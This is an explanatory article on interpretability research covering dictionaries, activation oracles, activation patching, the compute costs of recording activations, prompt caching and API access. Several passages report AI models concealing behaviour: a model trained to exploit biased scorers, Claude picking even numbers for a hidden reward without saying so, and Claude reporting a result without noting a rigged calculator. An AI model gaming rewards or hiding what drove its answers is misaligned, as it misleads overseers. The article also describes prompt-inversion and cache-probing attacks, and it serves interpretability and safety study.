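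The dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* contain about 16,000 to a million directions, of which 10 to 150 are meant to be active at a time. Researchers usually work out what a direction stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Barez and colleagues list several known problems: some directions never activate, some duplicate others, and training from a different random start can produce different directions.

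A dictionary also depends on its training text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system scoring its answers, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. A dictionary trained on ordinary text contained a direction for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting a biased scorer.

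### Describing activations in words

Since 2024, researchers have also trained language models to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) take a copy of the model they want to study and train it on about a million examples. In each example, the copy has to answer a question about a chatbot's hidden instructions, answer a yes-or-no question about a text, or predict the words just before or after the point where the activations came from.

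To use the oracle, a researcher saves some activation vectors from the original model and writes a prompt with one placeholder token for each vector, followed by a question. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each saved vector v to the oracle's own vector h at the matching placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This scales v to the same length as h, so that it is neither drowned out nor overwhelming. The oracle then writes an answer.

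The oracle could reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, in which case reading the text would work just as well. Karvonen and colleagues therefore included tests in which the text doesn't state the answer.

| Test | Activation Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: name a secret word that the model hints at but never states | 21% | 4% for the best earlier interpretability method |
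| Secret Side Constraint: recover a coded instruction that the model follows without mentioning it | 59% | 52% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| PersonaQA: given a made-up person's name, state facts learned in training (open-weight models) | about 14% | about 5% for an untrained copy |

On PersonaQA, an oracle for the closed model Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%. These scores are much better than guessing, but the oracles were wrong most of the time on two of the three tests. Their answers also don't indicate uncertainty.

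*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy sometimes understates what an oracle can detect. On one test for sycophancy, an oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, because it nearly always said "No". But its relative preference for "Yes" was higher when "Yes" was correct, giving an AUROC of 0.83. Asking repeatedly also helped. On Taboo, using one token's activations, 46.6% of single answers were right. In the 19.4% of cases where at least 8 of 10 answers agreed, 94.3% were right. For narrow tasks, simple probes still did at least as well as specially trained oracles.

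An oracle answers only the question it is given. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed the need for a question by training two models together. One describes an activation in ordinary language, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. A reconstruction score of 0 means the result is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means a perfect copy. Their systems scored 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models, so the descriptions carry much of the information in the activations, but not all of it.

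The descriptions can also contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentions. Claims were more reliable when they described broad themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased. The two studies used different models, which may explain the disagreement. Chen's alternative training method, which models the whole range of activations that could fit a description, slowed the increase.

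Such descriptions seem most useful for suggesting what to test. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. A separate analysis of how internal features influenced one another supported this account.

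### Activation patching

All the methods so far look for information in activations. Activation patching instead tests whether changing an activation changes the output:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" (the clean prompt) and "The Colosseum is in" (the corrupted prompt).
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
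4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the copy from the clean run. Compute everything after that point as usual.
5. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean one, then repeat for other components.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend measuring the output by the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A component that works against "Paris" might escape notice if we looked only at the probability of "Paris", since a probability that is already near zero can hardly fall. The normalized effect of a patch is

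effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. Then

effect = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

The patch has closed three-quarters of the gap. Because 2.5 is positive, the model now prefers "Paris" even though the prompt names the Colosseum.

An activation copied from a late layer already reflects everything that the earlier layers did in the clean run, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out. Several components along the same route could each have an effect of 0.75, so this value doesn't show that any one of them does 75% of the computation. The effect can also fall below 0 or above 1, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes. With the same clean and corrupted runs, a patched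 value of 5.2 would give an effect of 1.2, and −3.2 would give −0.2.

The result depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre locates components that handle the landmark, but translating the Colosseum prompt into Italian would locate those that handle the language. Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the token vectors instead of changing the words. When Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effects were two to five times as large with noise as with changed words. In another task, noise made a head known to help with the task appear to hurt performance, probably because it pushed the model into a state that ordinary text never produces.

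The direction of the patch matters too. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference using a component C that depends on two others, A and B:

| How C works | Put A's clean value into the corrupted run | Put A's corrupted value into the clean run |
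|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | Nothing changes, because B is still corrupted | The behaviour breaks |
| C needs either A or B | The behaviour returns | Nothing changes, because B still works |

So A can look irrelevant in one direction and essential in the other. Real models contain both arrangements. For instance, some attention heads are backups that become active when another head fails. One study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite found that these backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

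### What saved activations can't show

Step 4 of the procedure requires the weights. Someone who has only the saved activations and outputs from the two ordinary runs can calculate the 4 and the −2, but not the 2.5. No ordinary run combines the Colosseum prompt with an activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt, so calculating the 2.5 requires running the altered value through the remaining layers.

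Collecting more recordings doesn't solve this. Network B, the toy network described earlier, has a unit with value u = ReLU(x1 − x2) and a direct path with value d = x1 − x2, and it outputs 2u − d. In every ordinary run, u equals d when d is positive and zero otherwise, so the rule "output the absolute value of d and ignore u" fits every possible recording as well as the true rule does. But if u is forced to zero on the input (2, 1), the true rule gives −1 and the other gives 1. Recordings can't be used to tell which rule is right, because u is always 1 in an ordinary run when d is 1.

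Extra knowledge of the architecture can settle it. If the researcher knows that B's output is a weighted sum of u and d, two recorded runs are enough to find the weights, 2 and −1, but that amounts to recovering the missing weights. In a large model, a researcher could similarly try training a substitute for the missing layers on recorded inputs and outputs. The substitute might imitate ordinary runs very well, but its predictions about altered activations would be guesses until somebody checked them on the real model.

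Without the weights, recorded activations can show correlations, such as a particular direction being active when the model is about to refuse. A correlation isn't enough to explain how the model reaches its output, but it can be enough for a detector, including the monitors some companies run on their own models, because a detector only has to predict.

### Information that the model doesn't use

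The main objection to probes is that they may find information that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. A layer might contain the length of a sentence as a by-product of other processing. In an extreme case, a unit could track some property perfectly while all its outgoing weights are zero. A probe would then predict the property from that unit with 100% accuracy, even though deleting the unit would not change the model's output.

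The usual reply is to test for use by intervening. For a linear probe, the researcher can remove the part of the activation that the probe relies on:

h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w

With w = (2, −1) and h = (2, 1) from the earlier example, w·h is 3 and w·w is 5, so h′ is (0.8, 1.6). The same edit makes w·h′ zero for every input, so the probe can no longer tell inputs apart. The researcher then runs the remaining layers. If behaviour that should depend on the property changes while other abilities remain intact, the model was probably using that information. If nothing changes, the model may not have been using it, or may have had another copy elsewhere.

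Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a related test to verbal descriptions of activations. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number and gave it hidden instructions with a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random vector. The same technique changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" only about half the time.

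If adding a vector to the activations changes the output, the later layers can respond to the information it represents, but the vector may be much stronger than anything in the original run. Removing the information is a more direct test of whether the model relied on it for that particular input.

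## How much compute does it take to run a model and record its activations?

Recording, probing and patching all start with running the model. Researchers need memory to hold the weights, arithmetic to run the model, storage for the activations, and compute to train any tools such as sparse autoencoders. These requirements don't rise together. Some models need an enormous amount of memory but fairly little arithmetic, and some studies take a few days to run but produce more data than most laboratories can store.

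### Memory for the weights

The memory a model needs is the number of weights multiplied by the size of each. According to the technical report *Kimi K3* (2026), the open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026 has 2.8 trillion weights. They would take up 5.6 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, or 1.4 TB at 4 bits each.

Moonshot trained the model to work with 4-bit weights and released it in that form, so the smaller figure is the relevant one, though the actual files are slightly larger. AMD, which makes GPUs (the chips that run most large AI models), added up the sizes of all the arrays of numbers in the release and got 1.56 TB (AMD, 2026). About 2.72 trillion of the weights average 4.25 bits, because each small group of them also stores a shared scaling factor. The other 57 billion or so, mostly in the attention steps, take 16 bits each and add 114 gigabytes (GB).

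Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly all its layers contain 896 feed-forward networks, called experts, and each token goes through only 16 of them, plus two that every token uses. Processing a token therefore takes only 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion weights, but all of them have to stay in memory because the next token may go through different experts.

AMD loaded the model onto eight of its MI355X GPUs and estimates that the weights and the working data for one million-token text use 205 of the 288 gibibytes of memory on each. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a program for running large models, reports that the model barely fits on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs and needs at least 16 of the older B200s. AMD's estimate leaves out several kinds of working memory, which may explain why it shows more room to spare. A 16-bit copy would need at least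 19 MI355X GPUs for the weights alone and would be no more precise than the released files.

In its launch post *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI recommends running the model on 64 or more chips for speed and efficiency, though it fits on fewer. Eight are enough for a researcher who wants to run a few thousand prompts.

### A billion tokens through Llama 3.1 70B

Running a model takes about two operations per token for each weight it uses, a multiplication and an addition. This count leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention steps, which matter for very long texts. By that rule, Kimi K3 needs about 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, an older open-weight model that uses all 70 billion of its weights for every token, needs 1.4 × 10¹¹. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights but takes only one and a half times as much arithmetic per token.

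Llama's conventional design makes it a convenient example for the cost of storage. It has 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide. Saving the stream once per layer, at 2 bytes per number, takes

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes per token

or about 1.3 MB. A token's ID number fits in 4 bytes, so the activations take up more than 300,000 times as much space as the text they came from. For a billion tokens, the total is 1.3 petabytes (PB), enough to fill 66 hard drives of 20 TB each.

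The arithmetic is more manageable:

2 × 70 billion weights × 1 billion tokens = 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations

1.4 × 10²⁰ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ per second) = 350,000 seconds, or about 97 hours

The assumed speed is roughly what a single Nvidia H100, a GPU from 2022, can sustain in practice. Llama's 140 GB of weights don't fit on one H100, so the run would need several. Eight would finish in about 12 hours. Most laboratories could get 97 hours of GPU time more easily than a petabyte of disk space. The disks also have to be fast, since each GPU would produce about 3.7 GB of activations every second.

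Storage can therefore become the limit before arithmetic does. How soon depends on what the researcher wants to save:

| What the researcher saves from Llama 3.1 70B | Size |
|---|---|
| One layer, last token only, for 10,000 prompts | 164 MB |
| One layer, every token, for a billion tokens | 16.4 TB |
| All 80 layers, every token, for a billion tokens | 1.31 PB |
| The same, plus attention and feed-forward outputs | 3.93 PB |

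The data in the first row is enough to train many linear probes and fits on a phone. Sparse autoencoders need an amount closer to the second row, often activations from several billion tokens. Few questions require all the data in the last two rows, but a team that wants dictionaries for every layer will eventually need that much, even if it doesn't store it all at once.

A bigger model doesn't necessarily produce more activations. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 93 layers and a width of 7,168, so storing one vector per layer takes 1.33 MB per token, almost the same as for Llama. Most of Kimi K3's extra weights are in its experts, which don't widen the residual stream.

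In Kimi K3, each step receives a weighted mixture of up to nine sources, which vLLM's developers explain are saved vectors from earlier blocks of layers and the running total for the current block. A researcher who wants to trace a layer's input back to its sources therefore has to record the mixing weights too. These take up very little space, but software written for an ordinary residual stream, a single running total in which every layer's contribution counts equally, won't record them.

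### Saving activations or recomputing them

Anyone with the weights can save activations once or recompute them whenever they're needed. Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 PB) of activations when it built a public collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024, *Gemma Scope*). At 32 bits per number, the activations for 8 billion tokens from one place in one layer of the 9-billion-weight model filled about 110 TB.

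The team calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs no more than a tenth as much as generating them one more time. They also trained several dictionaries on the same saved activations, with different limits on how many directions could be active, and could retrain any of them later without running Gemma again.

Researchers can instead feed each activation to the autoencoder as the model produces it and then discard it, which takes hardly any disk space. Lieberum and colleagues concede that this is better when disks are too small or too slow, or when researchers already know exactly which settings they want.

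Whether it is cheaper to save activations or recompute them seems to depend a lot on prices and on how many layers are involved. If a GPU costs $3 an hour and disk space costs $10 per terabyte per month, rerunning Llama 3.1 70B over a billion tokens costs about $290. Keeping one layer's activations costs $164 a month, so saving them is cheaper if somebody needs them again within about seven weeks. If the layer is an early one, a rerun can stop there, which makes recomputing cheaper. Keeping all 80 layers costs about $13,000 a month, which would pay for 45 complete reruns. At those prices, it makes sense to save the activations of layers in regular use and recompute the rest.

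Reading saved activations back from disk can also be a bottleneck. A sparse autoencoder is tiny compared with the model that produced the activations, so it processes them very quickly. Lieberum and colleagues trained one with 131,072 directions on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, which took 45 milliseconds to process 4,096 activations. Each activation has 3,584 numbers of 4 bytes, so the disks had to deliver about 1.3 GB per second for a single training job. To reduce disk reads, the team had several jobs share one server, which read each batch once and passed it to all of them.

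### Training the dictionaries

At 45 milliseconds a batch, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours. A count of the operations confirms that training one dictionary takes fairly little compute. Its encoder and decoder have 2 × 131,072 × 3,584 weights, or about 940 million. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, three times as many as running, because it also involves computing how to adjust the weights. The total is 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, about a third of what it takes to run the 9-billion-weight Gemma over the same text.

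One run of the model can supply activations from every layer, but each place in each layer needs its own dictionary. The 9-billion-weight model has 42 layers with three places in each, so it needs 126 dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 2,000 autoencoders, covering several model sizes, dictionary sizes and sparsity settings. They estimate that the project used over 20% of the compute needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so the project took more than 6 × 10²², over 400 times as many as the Llama run.

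The successor project, Gemma Scope 2, was larger again. When McDougall and colleagues released it in December 2025, they reported storing about 110 PB of data and training over a trillion weights. The five Gemma 3 models it covers have about 44 billion weights between them, so the tools for studying these models are more than 20 times as large as the models themselves. (Anyone who downloads the collection can use one dictionary at a time, which is far less demanding.)

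Some of that growth comes from tools that span several layers. A cross-layer transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate a model's feed-forward steps. Each of its directions reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones, so it needs a set of weights for each pair of layers it connects. A model with L layers has L(L + 1)/2 of these pairs, counting each layer paired with itself. A 20-layer model has 210 pairs and a 60-layer model has 1,830, so tripling the depth makes the transcoder almost nine times as large.

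McDougall and colleagues used software that skips inactive directions, so the number of operations grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. The software doesn't reduce the number of weights, which they had to split across many chips. They also shortened training by starting from dictionaries already trained on single layers. Even so, they built full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion weights. For all five models, they built a tool that needs less compute and covers just four layers.

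### Collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model

The largest projects so far have saved activations more selectively. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a predecessor of Kimi K3. The model has a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for any one token, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*. Goodfire saved activations from a single layer for 3 billion tokens, about half the length of the English Wikipedia. They took up about 33 TB compressed, and saving all 61 layers would have taken about 2 PB.

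Each machine had eight GPUs and processed 14,000 tokens per second while recording. Ten machines finished the job in six hours, using 480 GPU-hours. The two-operations rule gives 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations for this job, or 133 GPU-hours at the speed assumed for Llama. The real job used between three and four times as many GPU-hours as this estimate. Splitting a model across GPUs and copying activations out both slow it down, and Goodfire doesn't specify which GPUs it used. An estimate of this kind is probably accurate enough to show whether a job will take a day or a month, but not to decide how many machines to reserve.

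The speed depended on software. At 100 tokens per second, which Goodfire gives as an example of a simple setup, the same job would take 347 days. Goodfire therefore modified SGLang, a program that companies use to serve models to many customers at once. Programs like this are fast because they rearrange the work, and the rearranging makes activations harder to record:

- They join tokens from unrelated texts into one long list and cut long texts into chunks. Goodfire had to attach a label to every activation so that it could match each one to its source afterwards.
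- They divide each layer's calculation among the eight GPUs, so a hook in the wrong place captures only part of the result. Goodfire recorded the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their results.
- They slow down badly if the GPUs have to wait for a disk. Goodfire first copied each activation to a reserved area of GPU memory, and a separate process then moved it to ordinary memory and on to disk while the model kept running.

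Goodfire also saved time by preparing the texts in advance and replaying them, instead of having the model write them while recording its activations. It estimated that a less careful approach on the same machines would have taken closer to a week.

Many researchers can't run a model as large as DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights. Goodfire trained two sparse autoencoders on R1 for *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* and published them with databases of the texts that activate each direction most strongly. Someone with a laptop can search those databases for a direction that seems to represent backtracking, for example, but can't run R1 to find out how strongly a new text activates it.

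### Patching thousands of components

Activation patching increases the arithmetic rather than the storage, because each component needs its own forward pass. Llama 3.1 70B has 64 attention heads in each of its 80 layers, so patching each head separately takes 5,120 forward passes for a single pair of prompts. With 20-token prompts, those passes require 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations. At the speed assumed earlier, they would take about 36 seconds, and a thousand pairs would take ten hours.

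Patching every neuron at every token of a long text takes too much compute to be practical. AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla 70B, an earlier Google DeepMind model. A prompt of 1,024 tokens has 2.7 billion combinations of a neuron and a token, and patching each of them would take about 31 years at roughly three patches per second.

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate. If a component's activation is a on the prompt under study and a′ on the contrasting prompt, then

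estimated effect = (a′ − a) · g

where g is the gradient, the rate at which the output score changes as a changes. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give a and a′ for every component. One backward pass, which works back through the network from the output, gives every g. A backward pass costs about as much as two forward passes, so the whole calculation costs about as much as four forward passes, compared with 5,120 for patching each of Llama's heads.

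The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate g from a to a′, which is often false for attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens and gives the first a share of σ(s), where s is the difference between their scores and σ is the squeezing function used in linear probes. If s is 8, the share is 0.9997 and its gradient is only 0.000335, because the share is already close to its maximum of 1. If a patch then lowers s to −2, the share drops to 0.12, a change of −0.88. The estimated change is −10 × 0.000335, or about −0.003, which is about 260 times too small.

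Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching misses important components for this reason, and also when a component's direct and indirect effects largely cancel. For instance, a component might raise the output score by 1.0 directly and lower it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

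The improved version recomputes the attention shares exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after that, which adds less compute than two forward passes. To deal with cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking a different layer each time, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. Llama would need 80 backward passes, which would still take far less compute than patching every head.

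The estimates can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimated and exact effects of connections between components and found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). The estimates tended to be about twice the true size.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch, rather than to the patched component itself. Their correction adds a second term:

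corrected effect = δ · g + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is a′ − a, and H measures how the gradient changes as a changes. In the attention example, the correction moves the estimate only from −0.003 to −0.020, because the change in s is large. The multi-step version splits the change into smaller pieces and recalculates g and H for each. With five pieces, the estimate becomes −0.95, reasonably close to the true −0.88.

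Results on real models are mixed. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model must identify which of two people a sentence refers to, and in the facts task, it completes a factual statement.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
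| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works very well for names in Llama but barely helps with facts. In Pythia, a small research model, the one-step version more than doubled the error. It also needs an extra backward pass for each component it corrects. An exact patch takes only one forward pass, so a researcher with a short list of doubtful components seems better off patching them.

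Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to rank all the components, then patching them exactly from the top of the list down. To check for anything the ranking missed, they patch random groups of the remaining components together. If those groups have little effect, a large undetected effect is unlikely.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use exact patches on some components to correct the estimates for the others. On a single prompt, the errors for many components tend to have the same sign. If five exact patches show that the estimates were too low by 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0, the median error is 0.3, and adding 0.3 to the unmeasured estimates should improve most of them. In Gemma-2-9B, they used some of 256 exact patches per layer to find the median error and the rest to measure the components with the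 largest estimated effects. The average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used all 256 on the components with the largest estimates.

The compute savings are greater when a study covers many prompts, because if attribution patching gets a component's effect wrong on one prompt, it usually gets it wrong in the same way on others. Zhang and colleagues measured these errors on a set of practice prompts and used them to correct each head's average effect on new prompts, without further patching. For factual statements, this cut the error in those averages by 75% to 79%. They project that the compute saved will exceed the compute used for the practice measurements within a few thousand prompts.

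## What happens to activations on a provider's servers, and what does an API return?

A company that sells access to a closed model computes the same kinds of activations as a researcher running an open-weight one. Its servers overwrite most activations within a fraction of a second but can keep some for hours. Customers' software usually reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which carries requests to the servers and returns very little besides text.

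### From prompt to reply

Companies rarely publish the dimensions of their closed models, so this example uses Llama 3.1 70B as a substitute. Suppose a customer sends it a 9,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token reply.

The server adds any hidden instructions to the customer's text and splits the result into tokens. It runs all the prompt's tokens through the layers together, a stage called prefill. At every layer, weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. After the last layer, the server draws the first token of the reply from the final token's logits.

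The server generates the rest of the reply in a slower stage called decoding. It runs each new token through all the layers to draw the next one, until the reply is complete. It converts the tokens back into text and usually sends the text to the customer as it is generated.

For each new token, the model's attention layers use the keys and values of every token before it. Later text can't change these, so the server saves them in the key/value cache, and the exchange takes 9,999 passes of a single token through the model. Without the cache, the server would have to process the prompt and the reply so far again for each new token, which adds up to about 9.5 million passes. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, the arithmetic would take 55 minutes instead of 3.5 seconds.

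The server needs the other activations only briefly. Each layer overwrites the old total of the residual stream with the new one. The software reuses the memory that held the queries, the attention shares and the feed-forward activations as soon as the layer has finished with them, and it discards the logits after drawing a token. Training requires keeping many of these values for the backward pass, but serving a model involves no backward pass.

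Overwriting them leaves room for more customers. Llama's 64 attention heads share eight sets of keys and values, each 128 numbers wide, so the cache takes

2 × 8 × 128 × 80 layers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

or about 0.33 MB, a quarter of the size of the residual stream. For the whole exchange, that makes 3.3 GB. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, and the weights take up 140 GB, which leaves space for the caches of about 150 such exchanges at once. If the server also kept the residual stream from every layer, it would have space for about 30.

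A provider's servers discard the residual stream and the feed-forward activations after each request, unless the company has set its software to save them. Keys and values are also activations, but companies have good reason to keep them after the reply is finished.

### Caching prompts between requests

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a developer's instructions or the earlier turns of a conversation. OpenAI explains in its guide to prompt caching that its servers save the key/value tensors (arrays of numbers) for this opening text and reuse them when a later request begins the same way. The match must be exact because changing one token can alter the activations of every token after it.

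For GPT-5.6 and later models, the shared opening must be at least 1,024 tokens long, and developers can set an entry's minimum lifetime to 30 minutes or 12 hours. Some older models have one setting that keeps entries for up to 24 hours and another that typically drops them after 5 to 10 minutes without use. OpenAI may keep an entry past its minimum lifetime, but its limit for stored tensors is 24 hours. It encrypts the tensors, stores them on the GPU machine and doesn't share them between organizations.

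With a 30-minute lifetime, saving an opening costs 1.25 times the normal price of its tokens, and each reuse costs 0.1 times that price on most of these models. Sending the same opening ten times therefore costs 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the normal price of sending it once, compared with 10 times without caching. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure service, offers similar caching and moves the tensors from memory to local storage when memory is full.

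The text itself often lasts longer. According to its guide to data controls, OpenAI by default keeps logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Because the company also has the weights, it could recreate the activations from a sufficiently exact log at any time in that period. Some customers have Zero Data Retention, an arrangement that keeps their text out of those logs. But OpenAI lists prompt caching as a limitation of this arrangement, so encrypted tensors may remain on a machine for up to 24 hours even when the company keeps no text. On GPT-5.6 and later, developers can avoid this by switching to a mode that caches only the text they mark, and marking none.

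Customers can see how many of a prompt's tokens came from the cache, but they can't read the cached tensors. In Microsoft's sample response, 1,408 of 1,566 prompt tokens came from the cache. This count can leak information when several people use the same application, because one of them could submit a guess at what another had sent and check whether the count shows a match. OpenAI calls this cache-hit probing and suggests that developers give each user a separate cache key to prevent it. The guess has to match a long opening section of the earlier prompt exactly, so probing is probably most useful for finding out whether someone has submitted a particular known document.

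The cache is also only part of the model's internal state. At each layer of Llama, a token's key and value together contain 2,048 numbers calculated from a residual stream of 8,192, so many different streams could produce the same key and value. For example, if the stream contained only two numbers and the key copied the first, (3, 1) and (3, 7) would both give a key of 3. The cache doesn't include the feed-forward activations or the queries, and without the queries it isn't enough to calculate how strongly one token attended to another.

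### What customers receive

According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main API, the model outputs text or structured JSON. For some models, customers can also get one internal result, the log-probabilities of up to 20 likely tokens at each position. These are computed from the logits at the end of the forward pass.

Access to log-probabilities has narrowed. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for them whenever the model is set to reason before answering, and two of the models it covers can't have reasoning turned off. Contributors to *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, trace the restriction to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. One contributor had wanted log-probabilities to score a model's confidence in its answers.

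The written reasoning is mostly hidden as well. Developers can ask OpenAI's API for a summary of it. According to OpenAI, the API can also return the reasoning in encrypted form, which a developer's software can't read but can send back with the next request.

| API and models | Log-probabilities | Reasoning | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol (late 2026) | No | Summary, or encrypted | No |
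| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna (late 2026) | Only with reasoning switched off | Summary, or encrypted | No |
| Anthropic: Claude 4 models (2025) | No | Summary | No |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 models (2025) | For some models | Summary | No |

All four groups return text. The rows for Anthropic and Google describe their APIs in 2025, and either company may have changed its settings since.

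### Reasons for not returning activations

The most obvious reason is the amount of data. The residual stream from every layer for the 10,000-token exchange with Llama is about 13 GB, while the text is about 40 KB. Downloading the activations over a 100-megabit connection would take more than 17 minutes.

Data volume is a good reason not to send every activation, but a much weaker reason not to send a selection. One layer's vector for one token is only 16 KB, smaller than the text of the exchange, and is often enough for a linear probe. Data volume also can't explain why OpenAI withholds log-probabilities for its reasoning models, since 20 log-probabilities take up about 80 bytes per token.

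Companies may be more worried about copying. Someone who trains an imitation of a closed model on its text learns one token at each position, while activations would provide thousands of numbers per layer at each position. One of Llama's layers has about 856 million weights, and ten exchanges of 10,000 tokens would supply 819 million output numbers for that layer, along with their inputs. That might not be enough to solve for the weights, but a copier could train a substitute for each layer separately, which should be easier than working out what all 80 layers do from the final text.

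Returning activations would also reveal trade secrets about a model's design. The length of an activation vector is the model's width, and activations from every layer would show its depth. Researchers have already recovered the width and last layer of some closed models through their APIs, though.

Privacy is another concern, because activations can reveal the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, under standard training, two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden states (the activation vectors at a given layer). It also introduces SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from those states.

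SIPIT recovers text from left to right. The attacker runs the model with different candidates for the first token until one produces the saved vector for that position. Later tokens can't affect that vector, so the attacker can keep that token and repeat the search for the next position. Llama has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so recovering a 10,000-token text would take at most 1.3 billion trials, or about five days of arithmetic on one H100. Using gradients to choose which candidates to try first can reduce the number of trials.

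The attacker needs the weights to run these trials. The attack in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also needs them, along with the tokenizer, and uses gradients to search for the text. These attacks therefore directly endanger anyone whose activations reach a person with a copy of the model. For instance, some systems run a model's first few layers on the user's device and send only the activations to a server, in the hope of keeping the text private. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) tests attacks on such systems and finds that even activations from deep layers can reveal the text.

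A prompt cache poses a similar risk. OpenAI points out that its cache stores tensors and not the original text, but someone with the weights may be able to recover the text from the tensors. In Llama's first layer, a token's value vector depends only on the token itself, because no attention step has yet brought in information from other tokens. An attacker could compute the value vector for every token in the vocabulary and look up each cached vector in that list. Encrypting the cache and deleting it quickly probably protect customers more than storing tensors instead of text does.

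Returning a customer's own activations could expose hidden instructions and hidden reasoning that the model processes along with the prompt, which the company or an application's developer may want to protect. The privacy risk is otherwise less obvious, since the customer already knows the prompt and doesn't have the weights. One of the attacks in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* trains a translation model to turn activations back into text. This requires many examples of texts with their activations, which an API that returned activations would supply. The company could add noise or round the numbers, two of the defences tested in the same paper, but this would probably make the activations less useful for research too.

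None of these reasons rules out more limited access. A company could leave out the positions that contain hidden text, return a single layer, or run a customer's probe on its own servers and return only the score.

### How companies use their own activations

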